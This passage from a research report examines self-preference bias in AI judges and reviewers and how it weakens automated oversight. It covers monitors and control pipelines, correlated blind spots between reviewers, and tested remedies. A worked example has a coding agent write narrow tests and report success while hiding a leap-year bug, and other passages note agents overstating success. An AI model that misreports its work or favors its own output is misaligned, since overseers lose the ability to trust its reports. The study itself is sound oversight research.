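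Stronger self-favoring on vague criteria isn't specific evidence of a motive, because a judge without any motive would show the same pattern. Vague criteria leave more room for ordinary error and for preferences about style. The better-than-average effect in people is larger for vague traits than for ones that others can verify, and Pombal and colleagues similarly found more self-favoring on medical criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy.

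The analogy is most misleading when researchers call a model judge's errors narcissism. In people, narcissism is a personality trait that involves a grandiose view of oneself, so the word suggests a tendency that is stable across situations. Model judges' preferences vary by task and by the measure used, and poor judgment explains most of the apparent self-preference in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments.

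A more modest judge is not always fairer, although the word also suggests it would be. GPT-5.6 Terra scores its own medical answers strictly but ranks them favorably. Zell and colleagues describe the reverse in people, whose self-ratings can be too high on average but still in nearly the right order.

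## What the bias does to automated oversight

A judge that scores every answer a point too high can still rank the answers correctly, so uniform inflation does little harm in training that uses only rankings. It does more harm in automated oversight, where models check other models' work because people can't read all of it. A model reviewing code usually looks at one change and either approves or rejects it. If it approves anything that scores 7 or more, an extra point on every score lets through all the changes that deserved a 6.

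Leniency of this kind is a problem whether or not the reviewer favors its own work. But a developer can measure general leniency by testing the reviewer on anyone's code, and then raise the threshold. Favoritism is harder to find because it appears only when the reviewer judges its own work. This difficulty matters more as developers come to use one model, or a few closely related ones, for every job from writing the code to evaluating the next model.

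### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself, to repair a billing program that never charges customers who joined on February 29. The agent makes the program charge them on March 1. This change works in ordinary years, but in leap years the program now charges them on both days.

The agent also writes tests for its fix. It left leap years out of the code, so it probably left them out of the tests too, and the code passes. The agent's own tests are therefore weaker evidence that the fix works than tests someone else wrote, even though neither depends on a judge's opinion.

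Next, a copy of the same model reviews the change. In a new conversation, it may miss the double charge for the same reason the first copy did. If the agent reviews the change in the same conversation where it wrote it, self-attribution bias can make it even more lenient, as Khullar and colleagues found for code. A person who knows the billing rules could still catch the mistake, and so could an older test that happens to include a leap year.

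The agent then reports to its user that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but a manager who reads only the report can't find the fault, because the report leaves out leap years just as the code does. Other false reports are easier to expose. If an agent claims that tests pass when it never ran them, running them will show whether they do.

The math experiments with small models suggest that an agent will overstate its success most on tasks it does badly, but those tasks were short and each had a single answer. In a long session, an agent's software may replace the older part of the transcript with a summary to save space, which is called compaction. If the agent writes the summary, a later reviewer reads the agent's account of that work instead of the work itself. Khullar and colleagues say they did not study how compaction interacts with self-attribution bias.

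So far the mistake affects one company's customers. It can spread further if the developer has a judge model grade transcripts of agents' work and trains on the ones with high grades. A judge that accepts the report gives this transcript a high grade, and training makes everything in it more likely, including the narrow tests and the confident summary. Ranking several attempts at the same task wouldn't help, because a judge that doesn't check for leap years gives no credit to an attempt that handles them correctly.

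Graders can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to authorship. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had judges check the same answer against a single rule and against a longer set of rules that contained it. In one answer, a model told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this answer against only a rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked it against the whole Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

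Almost all such inconsistencies were lenient, and every model in the study produced them more often as the set of rules grew. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. This leniency isn't favoritism, since nothing suggests that the judge would treat a rival's transcript more harshly. But a grader that works through a long rulebook may be lenient and also favor its own output, and both errors turn violations into passes.

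The last job is to evaluate the next model. Because of self-preference, the old version may favor its own answers over its successor's when it is the judge and understate the progress, while the new version as judge may overstate it. If the comparison is with a competitor's model, either version could favor the model related to it. None of these comparisons would reveal the billing mistake unless one of the evaluation tasks involved a leap year and something other than the model checked the bill.

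### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A fault gets through this pipeline only if every check misses it, so the number of faults that get through depends heavily on whether the checks miss the same ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty patches, and a patch is deployed only if both approve it. Of 1,000 faulty patches, the first reviewer approves 200. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it approves 40 of those.

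Suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and 100 of the 1,000 patches contain a kind of mistake that this model never notices. Each reviewer still overlooks 200 patches in total, so it overlooks 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. Both reviewers approve the 100 patches with the hidden mistake and about 900 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 11 of the others, for a total of 111.

| Number of reviewers | Faulty patches that get through, independent errors | Faulty patches that get through, shared blind spot |
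|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |

With the shared blind spot, a third reviewer removes only ten more faulty patches, and no number of copies can bring the total below 100. For any pair of reviewers with the same miss rate *m*:

share of faulty patches that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same patches. In the example, ρ is about 0.44. Testing the reviewers one at a time can't reveal ρ, since each catches 80% of the faults whether or not their misses are correlated.

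An unrelated reviewer can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one from the same family. If an unrelated model misses 30% of faulty patches, independently of the first reviewer, only 60 of the 200 that the first reviewer missed get through. However, independent reviewers also reject more sound patches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound patches, two independent reviewers together reject 9.75%, while two that object to the same patches reject 5%.

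The example so far assumes no favoritism. Suppose the first reviewer also wrote the patches, and leniency toward its own code makes it overlook 300 faulty ones, including the 100 with the hidden mistake. About 122 faulty patches then get through if the second copy judges as before, and about 144 if it is just as lenient. With these invented numbers, the shared blind spot lets through more faulty patches than the favoritism does, though strong enough favoritism would reverse this. Even if a developer removed every sign of authorship from the code, the 111 faulty patches that get through without favoritism would still get through.

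### Why a self-reviewing model can pass its tests

Developers need to know how well a reviewer works before they rely on it. The easiest way to find out is to collect patches whose test results they already have and see whether the reviewer can tell the good ones from the bad. They can reuse the collection for every new model. But those patches come from other models or from people, and the reviewer may later mostly review patches it wrote itself.

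Suppose that on the fixed collection a reviewer gives faulty patches an average score of 3 out of 10 and sound patches an average of 8. Scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. The developer lets the reviewer approve any patch that scores above 6. In use, the reviewer scores its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them, and its faulty patches average 2 points higher while its sound ones average the same as before.

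| | Test on fixed patches, threshold 6 | Own patches in use, threshold 6 | Own patches in use, threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches approved | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| Sound patches approved | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These AUROC values match those Khullar and colleagues measured for GPT-5's own patches in a fresh context and in the previous-turn format. In this example, the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 means that the reviewer approves eleven times as many faulty patches. A developer who learned of the problem could raise the threshold to 8, but the reviewer would then reject half of the sound patches. The factor of eleven is only an illustration, since real scores may not follow a normal distribution.

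Developers also have practical reasons to choose the weaker arrangement. As Khullar and colleagues point out, having the agent rate its work in a follow-up question is simple to build and saves computation, because the system can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. On fixed examples, this format often looks about as good as a review in a new conversation, so a developer who tests only on such examples sees no reason to use the better format.

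Liao and colleagues' result implies a similar gap even without favoritism. A judge will look stricter when developers test it one rule at a time than when its prompt contains the whole rulebook. The researchers suspect training makes this worse, because developers typically reward models rule by rule and then expect them to follow the entire set.

### Claude as author, reviewer and rater

Anthropic has published more than most companies about using its own models in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that an automated Claude reviewer checks all proposed code changes, and that some people already see human review as a bottleneck. Claude models therefore write most of the changes and also help review them. The risk of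 self-attribution bias depends on whether the reviewer reads the change in a new conversation, but a blind spot shared by the author and reviewer would matter either way.

Models also monitor the agents while they work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and sends about 100,000 a week to further automated review, which passes about 50 to people.

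Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system picks out one or two transcripts in every thousand. By that figure, it reads 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see about one in every one to two million. The people at the end won't see whatever the automated stages overlook. The counts also don't show how often the monitors miss something, because well-behaved agents and a lenient monitor would both produce a low rate of blocked actions. To tell which is the case, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts that the monitors passed. If Claude models do the monitoring, the sample would need to be large enough to include the kinds of mistake that Claude tends to miss.

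#### Rating its own share of the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude now does. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. None of it had reached AL5.

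Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which draw on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

A self-favoring rater could substantially inflate the share of work Claude is reported to lead, because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on judgment. Suppose Claude led 10% of the work and collaborated on 80%. If the rater wrongly labeled one in five "collaborates" tasks as "leads", it would add 16 points and report that Claude led 26%.

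The February figure limits how large such an error can be. If the same rater had made the same error then, a reported share below 1% would mean that less than 5% of the work was at the "collaborates" level. If that level actually made up closer to half of the work in February, the rater moved up fewer than one in 50 of those tasks, and the same error rate would add less than 2 points to the August figure. Nearly all of the rise would then be real, provided that the rater and its standards stayed the same. Switching to a newer Claude as rater between the two dates would weaken this argument.

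#### What outside evaluators could check

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about their use of the models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The review shows that an outside reader can find faults in a company's account of itself, and that replacing a model rater with the staff who use the model wouldn't automatically give an accurate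 answer.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR later had much closer access, analyzing about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible for much of it.

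METR cautions that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that messier work may be improving more slowly. A language model grader could also give newer versions of a related model some credit for familiar wording. Reporting results separately for tasks graded by programs and tasks graded by models would show whether that happens.

Readers can check only part of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were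 uncertain how to read it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main points, though that judgment comes from outside the company and its models.

Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. If they rated a sample of the same work records themselves, they could measure the index's error directly.

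### Reasons for limited concern

Much of this argument assumes that models favor their own work strongly, and the best-controlled experiments suggest that many don't. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, 44% of the results showed no bias or a negative one after the researchers subtracted the votes for substitute answers. The results for everyday requests in AlpacaEval show which judges still had a bias:

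| Judge | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for the substitute | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges are close to guessing and have no measurable favoritism. The largest judge votes for its own worse answers less than half as often as the smallest, so it is the safer reviewer overall, but it is about twice as likely to make this mistake for itself as for another model. Gemma 2 9B is an exception to the pattern, with a larger excess of 22.9 points. On reading-comprehension questions, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B voted for their own wrong answers about a third of the time, but voted for the substitutes even more often.

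This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a reviewer that is lenient toward every author still lets bad work through. But a developer can detect that weakness with outside examples and correct it with ordinary improvements, without working out who wrote what. The judges in these experiments also compared two answers to the same question, so the results don't show how often a model approves its own code when it has nothing to compare it with.

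The pipeline also faces outside checks at many points. A compiler rejects code that doesn't run, a project's older tests come from people who had different cases in mind, and users complain when something breaks. The billing mistake would probably be discovered on the next leap day, when the first customers noticed two charges.

Such checks work best where a mistake has a visible effect. An agent that chooses a poor research question or grades an essay too kindly produces no error message or double charge. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and reports its advice to validate AI graders against human experts. In open-ended work, comparison with experts may be the only check that doesn't come from another model.

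## Ways to reduce the bias and how well they work

Researchers have tested most remedies for self-favoring bias on stand-alone judges, which grade a fixed set of answers, and only a few inside a training loop. A remedy that works in one setting may do nothing in the other. For example, removing a judge's uniform bonus for its own answers lets it compare them more fairly with other models' answers, but changes nothing in a self-rewarding loop, where the bonus already cancels out.

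### Evidence from outside the loop

Tests and reference answers work against every cause of the bias, because their results don't depend on who wrote the answer being graded. They kept inflation from growing in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and greatly reduced it in Xu and colleagues' translation experiment.

Such checks fail when they cover too little. A model can reach the right number through faulty steps, and a mathematical proof has no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier is a language model that lists a proof's faults and then scores it, and in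 training it earned:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that correctly gives a proof a 0 earns this reward in full even if the faults it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore also had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, trained a meta-verifier on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier also produced these averages, some of the rise may come from analyses that get higher grades from it without being better.

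Expert labels became expensive as the proofs improved and their errors grew subtler. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts in stages, and in the last two rounds the models did all the labeling:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults in each analysis are real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. It gets a 1 only if no analysis finds a genuine fault.
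4. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Running the verifier many times counteracts leniency, because a fault it usually overlooks needs to turn up in only a few of the analyses. If a single analysis catches a fault 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the model never notices that kind of fault, 64 analyses are no better than one. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure.

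For tasks such as essays and advice, the main outside evidence is a sample of human grades. A developer who wants to know a model's score inflation to within *e* points, with 95% confidence, needs about this many graded answers:

n = (1.96 × SD ÷ e)²

If the gap between self-scores and human scores has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, the developer needs 62 answers to measure inflation to within half a point and 1,537 to measure it to within a tenth. Based on Yang and colleagues' estimate, three annotators cost $2.50 to $3.75 per answer, so the small sample costs roughly $155 to $230 and the large one $3,800 to $5,800. Repeating the small sample after every training round would be affordable and would reveal gaps as large as those in the experiments on small models. Separating favoritism from general leniency requires a similar sample of other models' answers.

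Human grades are imperfect too. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators graded each of 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. All three agreed 81% of the time, but most answers got high marks, so much of that agreement could be chance. After a correction for chance, agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

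### A different judge

Having another model do the judging removes the judge's own answers from the comparison, but it may not remove the bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models and had all nine judge them. They then fitted this equation, which also adjusts for the quality being graded:

judge's score = a + b × (human score) + g (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a related model wrote it)

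The human score controls for quality, so *g* measures how much higher a judge scores its own answer than an equally good one by an unrelated model, and *f* measures the same for answers by other models from the judge's company. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own companies, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than equally good ones by unrelated models.

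The bias was roughly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about 0.02. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, the top of the scale. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 as the judge of GPT-4o's answers would probably not settle which of the two leading models was better.

Judges can also favor models from other companies that make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity with a formula of the following kind:

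similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities for every option.

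Nine judges then marked free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

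More accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, which explains part of the correlation. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the nine judges still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. A judge without an answer key approves answers it would have given itself, so the remaining correlation may come from shared errors rather than a preference for similar models. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes it harder to find an independent judge among the leading models.

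Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, recommend a majority vote among several judges. Wataoka and colleagues and Spiliopoulou and colleagues also suggest panels, but none of the three studies measures how much a panel reduces the bias. Averaging the judges' scores should work well against a bias that only one judge has. If one of three judges scores an answer 0.06 too high, the panel's average is 0.02 too high. If all three overvalue the same feature by 0.06, the average is still 0.06 too high, and the panel has used three times as many judge calls as a single judge.

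A developer can also test candidate judges and keep the fair ones. Of the 20 models Yang and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B reliably picked the better of two clearly unequal answers and showed little bias for or against themselves. The researchers recommend repeating the test periodically, because a judge's behavior can change between versions.

Evidence from training with outside judges is mixed. An external reward model helped Llama 2 greatly in *CREAM*, but larger judges made little difference in *Grad2Reward*. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, in 180 runs covering 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model gained more when the two models' mistakes differed more. This suggests that using a different judge adds knowledge as well as reducing bias, but each run used fixed labels and didn't feed the new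 model's judgments back into training.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing authorship labels is easy and prevents the score shifts that the words "your own" cause. Model names also affect scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites an experiment with three commercial judges in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

Placing the answer in a new conversation removes the effect of position that Khullar and colleagues measured. This takes extra computation because the system has to process the task and the answer again. A new conversation doesn't help with errors that the model can't detect in any conversation.

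Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise the answer's style as well. In their test, two models each answered a multiple-choice question about a passage of about 4,200 words and explained their choice, and a judge picked the better answer. They kept only the pairs with exactly one right answer and the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. An unrelated model then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table shows the results for four judges when their own answer was wrong, and how often each judge identified its own answer overall.

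| Judge | Picks the right answer, original | Picks the right answer, after synonyms | Recognizes its own answer, original | Recognizes its own answer, after synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement is consistent but small. After the change, Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer in about two-thirds of these cases. The synonyms don't seem to have lowered the quality of the answers, since 30 annotators who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference. The same edits had less effect on the judges when another model had written the answer.

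Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but the table supports this only loosely. Mistral Small gained the most, although it had almost never recognized its own answers beforehand. Reduced familiarity explains the improvement equally well, because an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

The synonyms can also lead a judge to reject its own right answers. Across all pairs, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the judges may have had little favoritism to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original test with substitute answers, Llama 4 Scout showed an excess preference of 6.5 points for its own wrong answers, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed none.

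Mahbub and Feng tried to hide authorship more thoroughly by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, to put both answers in the judge's style. But the judges became better at recognizing their own answers and chose their own wrong ones more often. The researchers conclude that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. Style still mattered in another test, where the three stronger judges were more willing to accept the rival's correct choice when it was paired with an explanation written by the judge.

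They also had a separate model restyle the judge's code without changing what it did. After restyling, Llama 3.3 70B picked GPT-3.5's correct program over its own wrong one 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. Llama 3.1 70B improved less, from 25.7% to 35.3%, and not at all against three of its six opponents. Judging by the percentages, some of these comparisons seem to rest on 15 cases or fewer.

Disguising only the judge's own answer isn't possible in a self-rewarding loop, because the judge wrote all the candidates. Mahbub and Feng didn't test disguising both answers. Randomly rewording all the candidates would add noise to how familiar they are to the judge, but the judge would still prefer typical wording.

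### Changing how the judge decides

Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt. They ask the judge to choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on at least three of the five wins. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a single overall impression more easily than five specific choices. They report that this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four judges with strong self-preference, without making them worse at recognizing a clearly better answer.

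LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of that average. Its bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.31 to about 0.09, which is still above the researchers' threshold of 0.08 for a biased judge. The other three judges improved by only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. The paper describes the baseline once as a single choice between two answers and once as separate scores for each, so part of the improvement may come from the change in format. The method also needs more computation, since the judge makes five decisions per comparison.

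Asking the judge to reason before it decides does not reliably reduce the bias. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that it helps.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it reads). They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and had three unrelated models vote on which summary was better. In one version, they averaged Llama's activations over cases where it judged fairly, subtracted the average over cases where it wrongly favored itself, and added the difference to its activations while it was judging. In another, they found the numbers to add by optimization.

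The table shows the share of votes that each method changed. For comparison, the last row shows the result if the judge always voted for the other model.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged activations, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
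| Optimized activations, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimized activations, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Always voting for the other model | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The 97% is less impressive when compared with the last row, because the averaged activations mostly seem to turn the judge against its own summaries, good or bad. Suppose a judge makes 100 decisions, of which 30 are unjustified votes for itself, 40 are justified votes for itself and 30 are justified votes for the other model. Its errors rise from 30 to about 43 with the averaged activations and hidden authorship, and fall to about 22 with DPO training.

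Barzdukas and colleagues say the DPO training used all the examples of the three kinds, so it might do worse on new articles. They list a simple reminder about self-preference as changing none of the unjustified votes, 88% of the justified votes for the other model and 100% of the justified votes for the judge itself. The last two numbers would make more sense as shares of votes that stayed the same. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and the study covers only one small judge and one kind of task.

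Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving each one less weight on texts that it finds unusually predictable, but they didn't test this. By their own account, texts that surprise a model are often about subjects it knows poorly, so the weighting could count a judge least on the subjects it understands best. Developers also can't use this method with models whose probabilities they can't see, such as GPT-4.

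Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose estimating the bonus a judge gives its own answers and subtracting it from their scores. If a judge gives its own answer 0.95 and a rival's 0.94, and its usual bonus to itself is 0.02, the corrected scores are 0.93 and 0.94, so the rival's answer ranks higher. This takes little work once human grades exist, but the bonus varies with the task and the quality being graded, so an estimate from summaries may be wrong for advice. Because the correction is an average, it can't fix a judge that is lenient mainly toward its own bad answers. It also has no effect in a self-rewarding loop.

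The methods designed for self-training loops, such as the regularizer in *CREAM* and Zhou and colleagues' training for internal consistency, reduce noise but can't remove a preference that the judgments share.

### Changing what earns the reward

Keeping a model's self-grade out of its reward, as in Africa and Ting's grade-ignored condition, removes the incentive to inflate the grade but doesn't teach the model to grade accurately.

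DeepSeek's training also rewards accurate self-grading. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and then analyzed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore asked the model for a proof and a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the written self-analysis)

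Accuracy is 1 minus the absolute difference between the self-score and the verifier's score. The meta-verifier grades the written analysis. A response in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table shows the reward when the analysis gets full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model gives itself 1 | Model gives itself 0.5 | Model gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
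| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A failed proof with a perfect self-score earns 0, but it would have earned full marks in Africa and Ting's self-graded condition. Admitting the failure earns 0.24. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 whatever score the model gives it, so the reward still favors attempting a correct proof.

But the formula does not quite reward calibrated confidence. Suppose a model's proofs are either right or worthless, and it believes each has a 60% chance of being right. The self-assessment part of its reward averages 0.144 if it claims a score of 1, 0.12 if it claims 0.5 and 0.096 if it claims 0. Its best strategy is to claim a 1 every time, even though its proofs deserve an average of 0.6. If the formula penalized the squared error and allowed any self-score between 0 and 1, the best claim would be 0.6.

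Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each of 31 difficult olympiad problems 32 times. The verifier scored the proof the model rated highest much higher than the model's average proof. Human experts graded the final proofs for three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

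These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses, and then ran up to 16 rounds of revision. The paper doesn't compare this model with one trained without the reward for self-assessment, so it doesn't show how much that reward contributed. The writer and the verifier are also closely related, since each round of proof training starts from the verifier's weights. An error that both tend to miss would raise both the self-score and the verifier's score, and the reward would treat the self-score as accurate.

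Rewards for accurate self-assessment could also work outside mathematics, and *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* suggests that such training needs few examples. OpenAI's confession method also depends on accurate self-assessment. The confession follows the answer in the same conversation, so self-attribution bias could make it too favorable. A grader that rewards honest confessions therefore needs evidence of what the model did, such as test results or a record of its actions, because with only the confession it would reward whatever sounds honest.

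### Which remedy addresses which cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Where researchers tested it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reference answers | All five causes, within what they check | Training loops | Many tasks have none |
| Verifier trained on expert scores, Shao and colleagues | Shared blind spots, reward incentive | Training loop | The writer and the verifier are related |
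| Regular samples of human grades | Can reveal any cause | Mostly stand-alone judges | Small biases need large samples |
| Unrelated judge | Familiarity, recognition, position, some blind spots | Both | Models increasingly make the same mistakes |
| Panel of judges | Familiarity, some blind spots | Proposed in the studies above, without a test | Keeps any preference its members share |
| No authorship labels | Recognition, when the prompt names the author | Stand-alone judges | The text itself can reveal the author |
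| Fresh conversation | Position | Stand-alone judges | Leaves blind spots in place |
| Synonyms or restyled code, Mahbub and Feng | Recognition or familiarity | Stand-alone judges | Small gains, and some right answers lose |
| Five separate choices, Yang and colleagues | Probably familiarity | Stand-alone judges | Most of the gain came from one model |
| Activation steering, Barzdukas and colleagues | Probably recognition | One stand-alone judge | Also reverses justified votes |
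| Less weight for predictable text, Wataoka and colleagues | Familiarity | Untested | Discounts judges on subjects they know well |
| Subtracting the average bonus, Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Familiarity and recognition, on average | Bias measured, correction untested | Has no effect when one model writes every answer |
| Consistency between judgments | None of the five directly, but reduces noise | Training loops | Judgments can agree on a mistake |
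| Grade kept out of the reward | Reward incentive | Training | Doesn't teach accurate grading |
| Reward for accurate self-assessment, Shao and colleagues | Reward incentive, and possibly position | Training loop | Only as reliable as the verifier |
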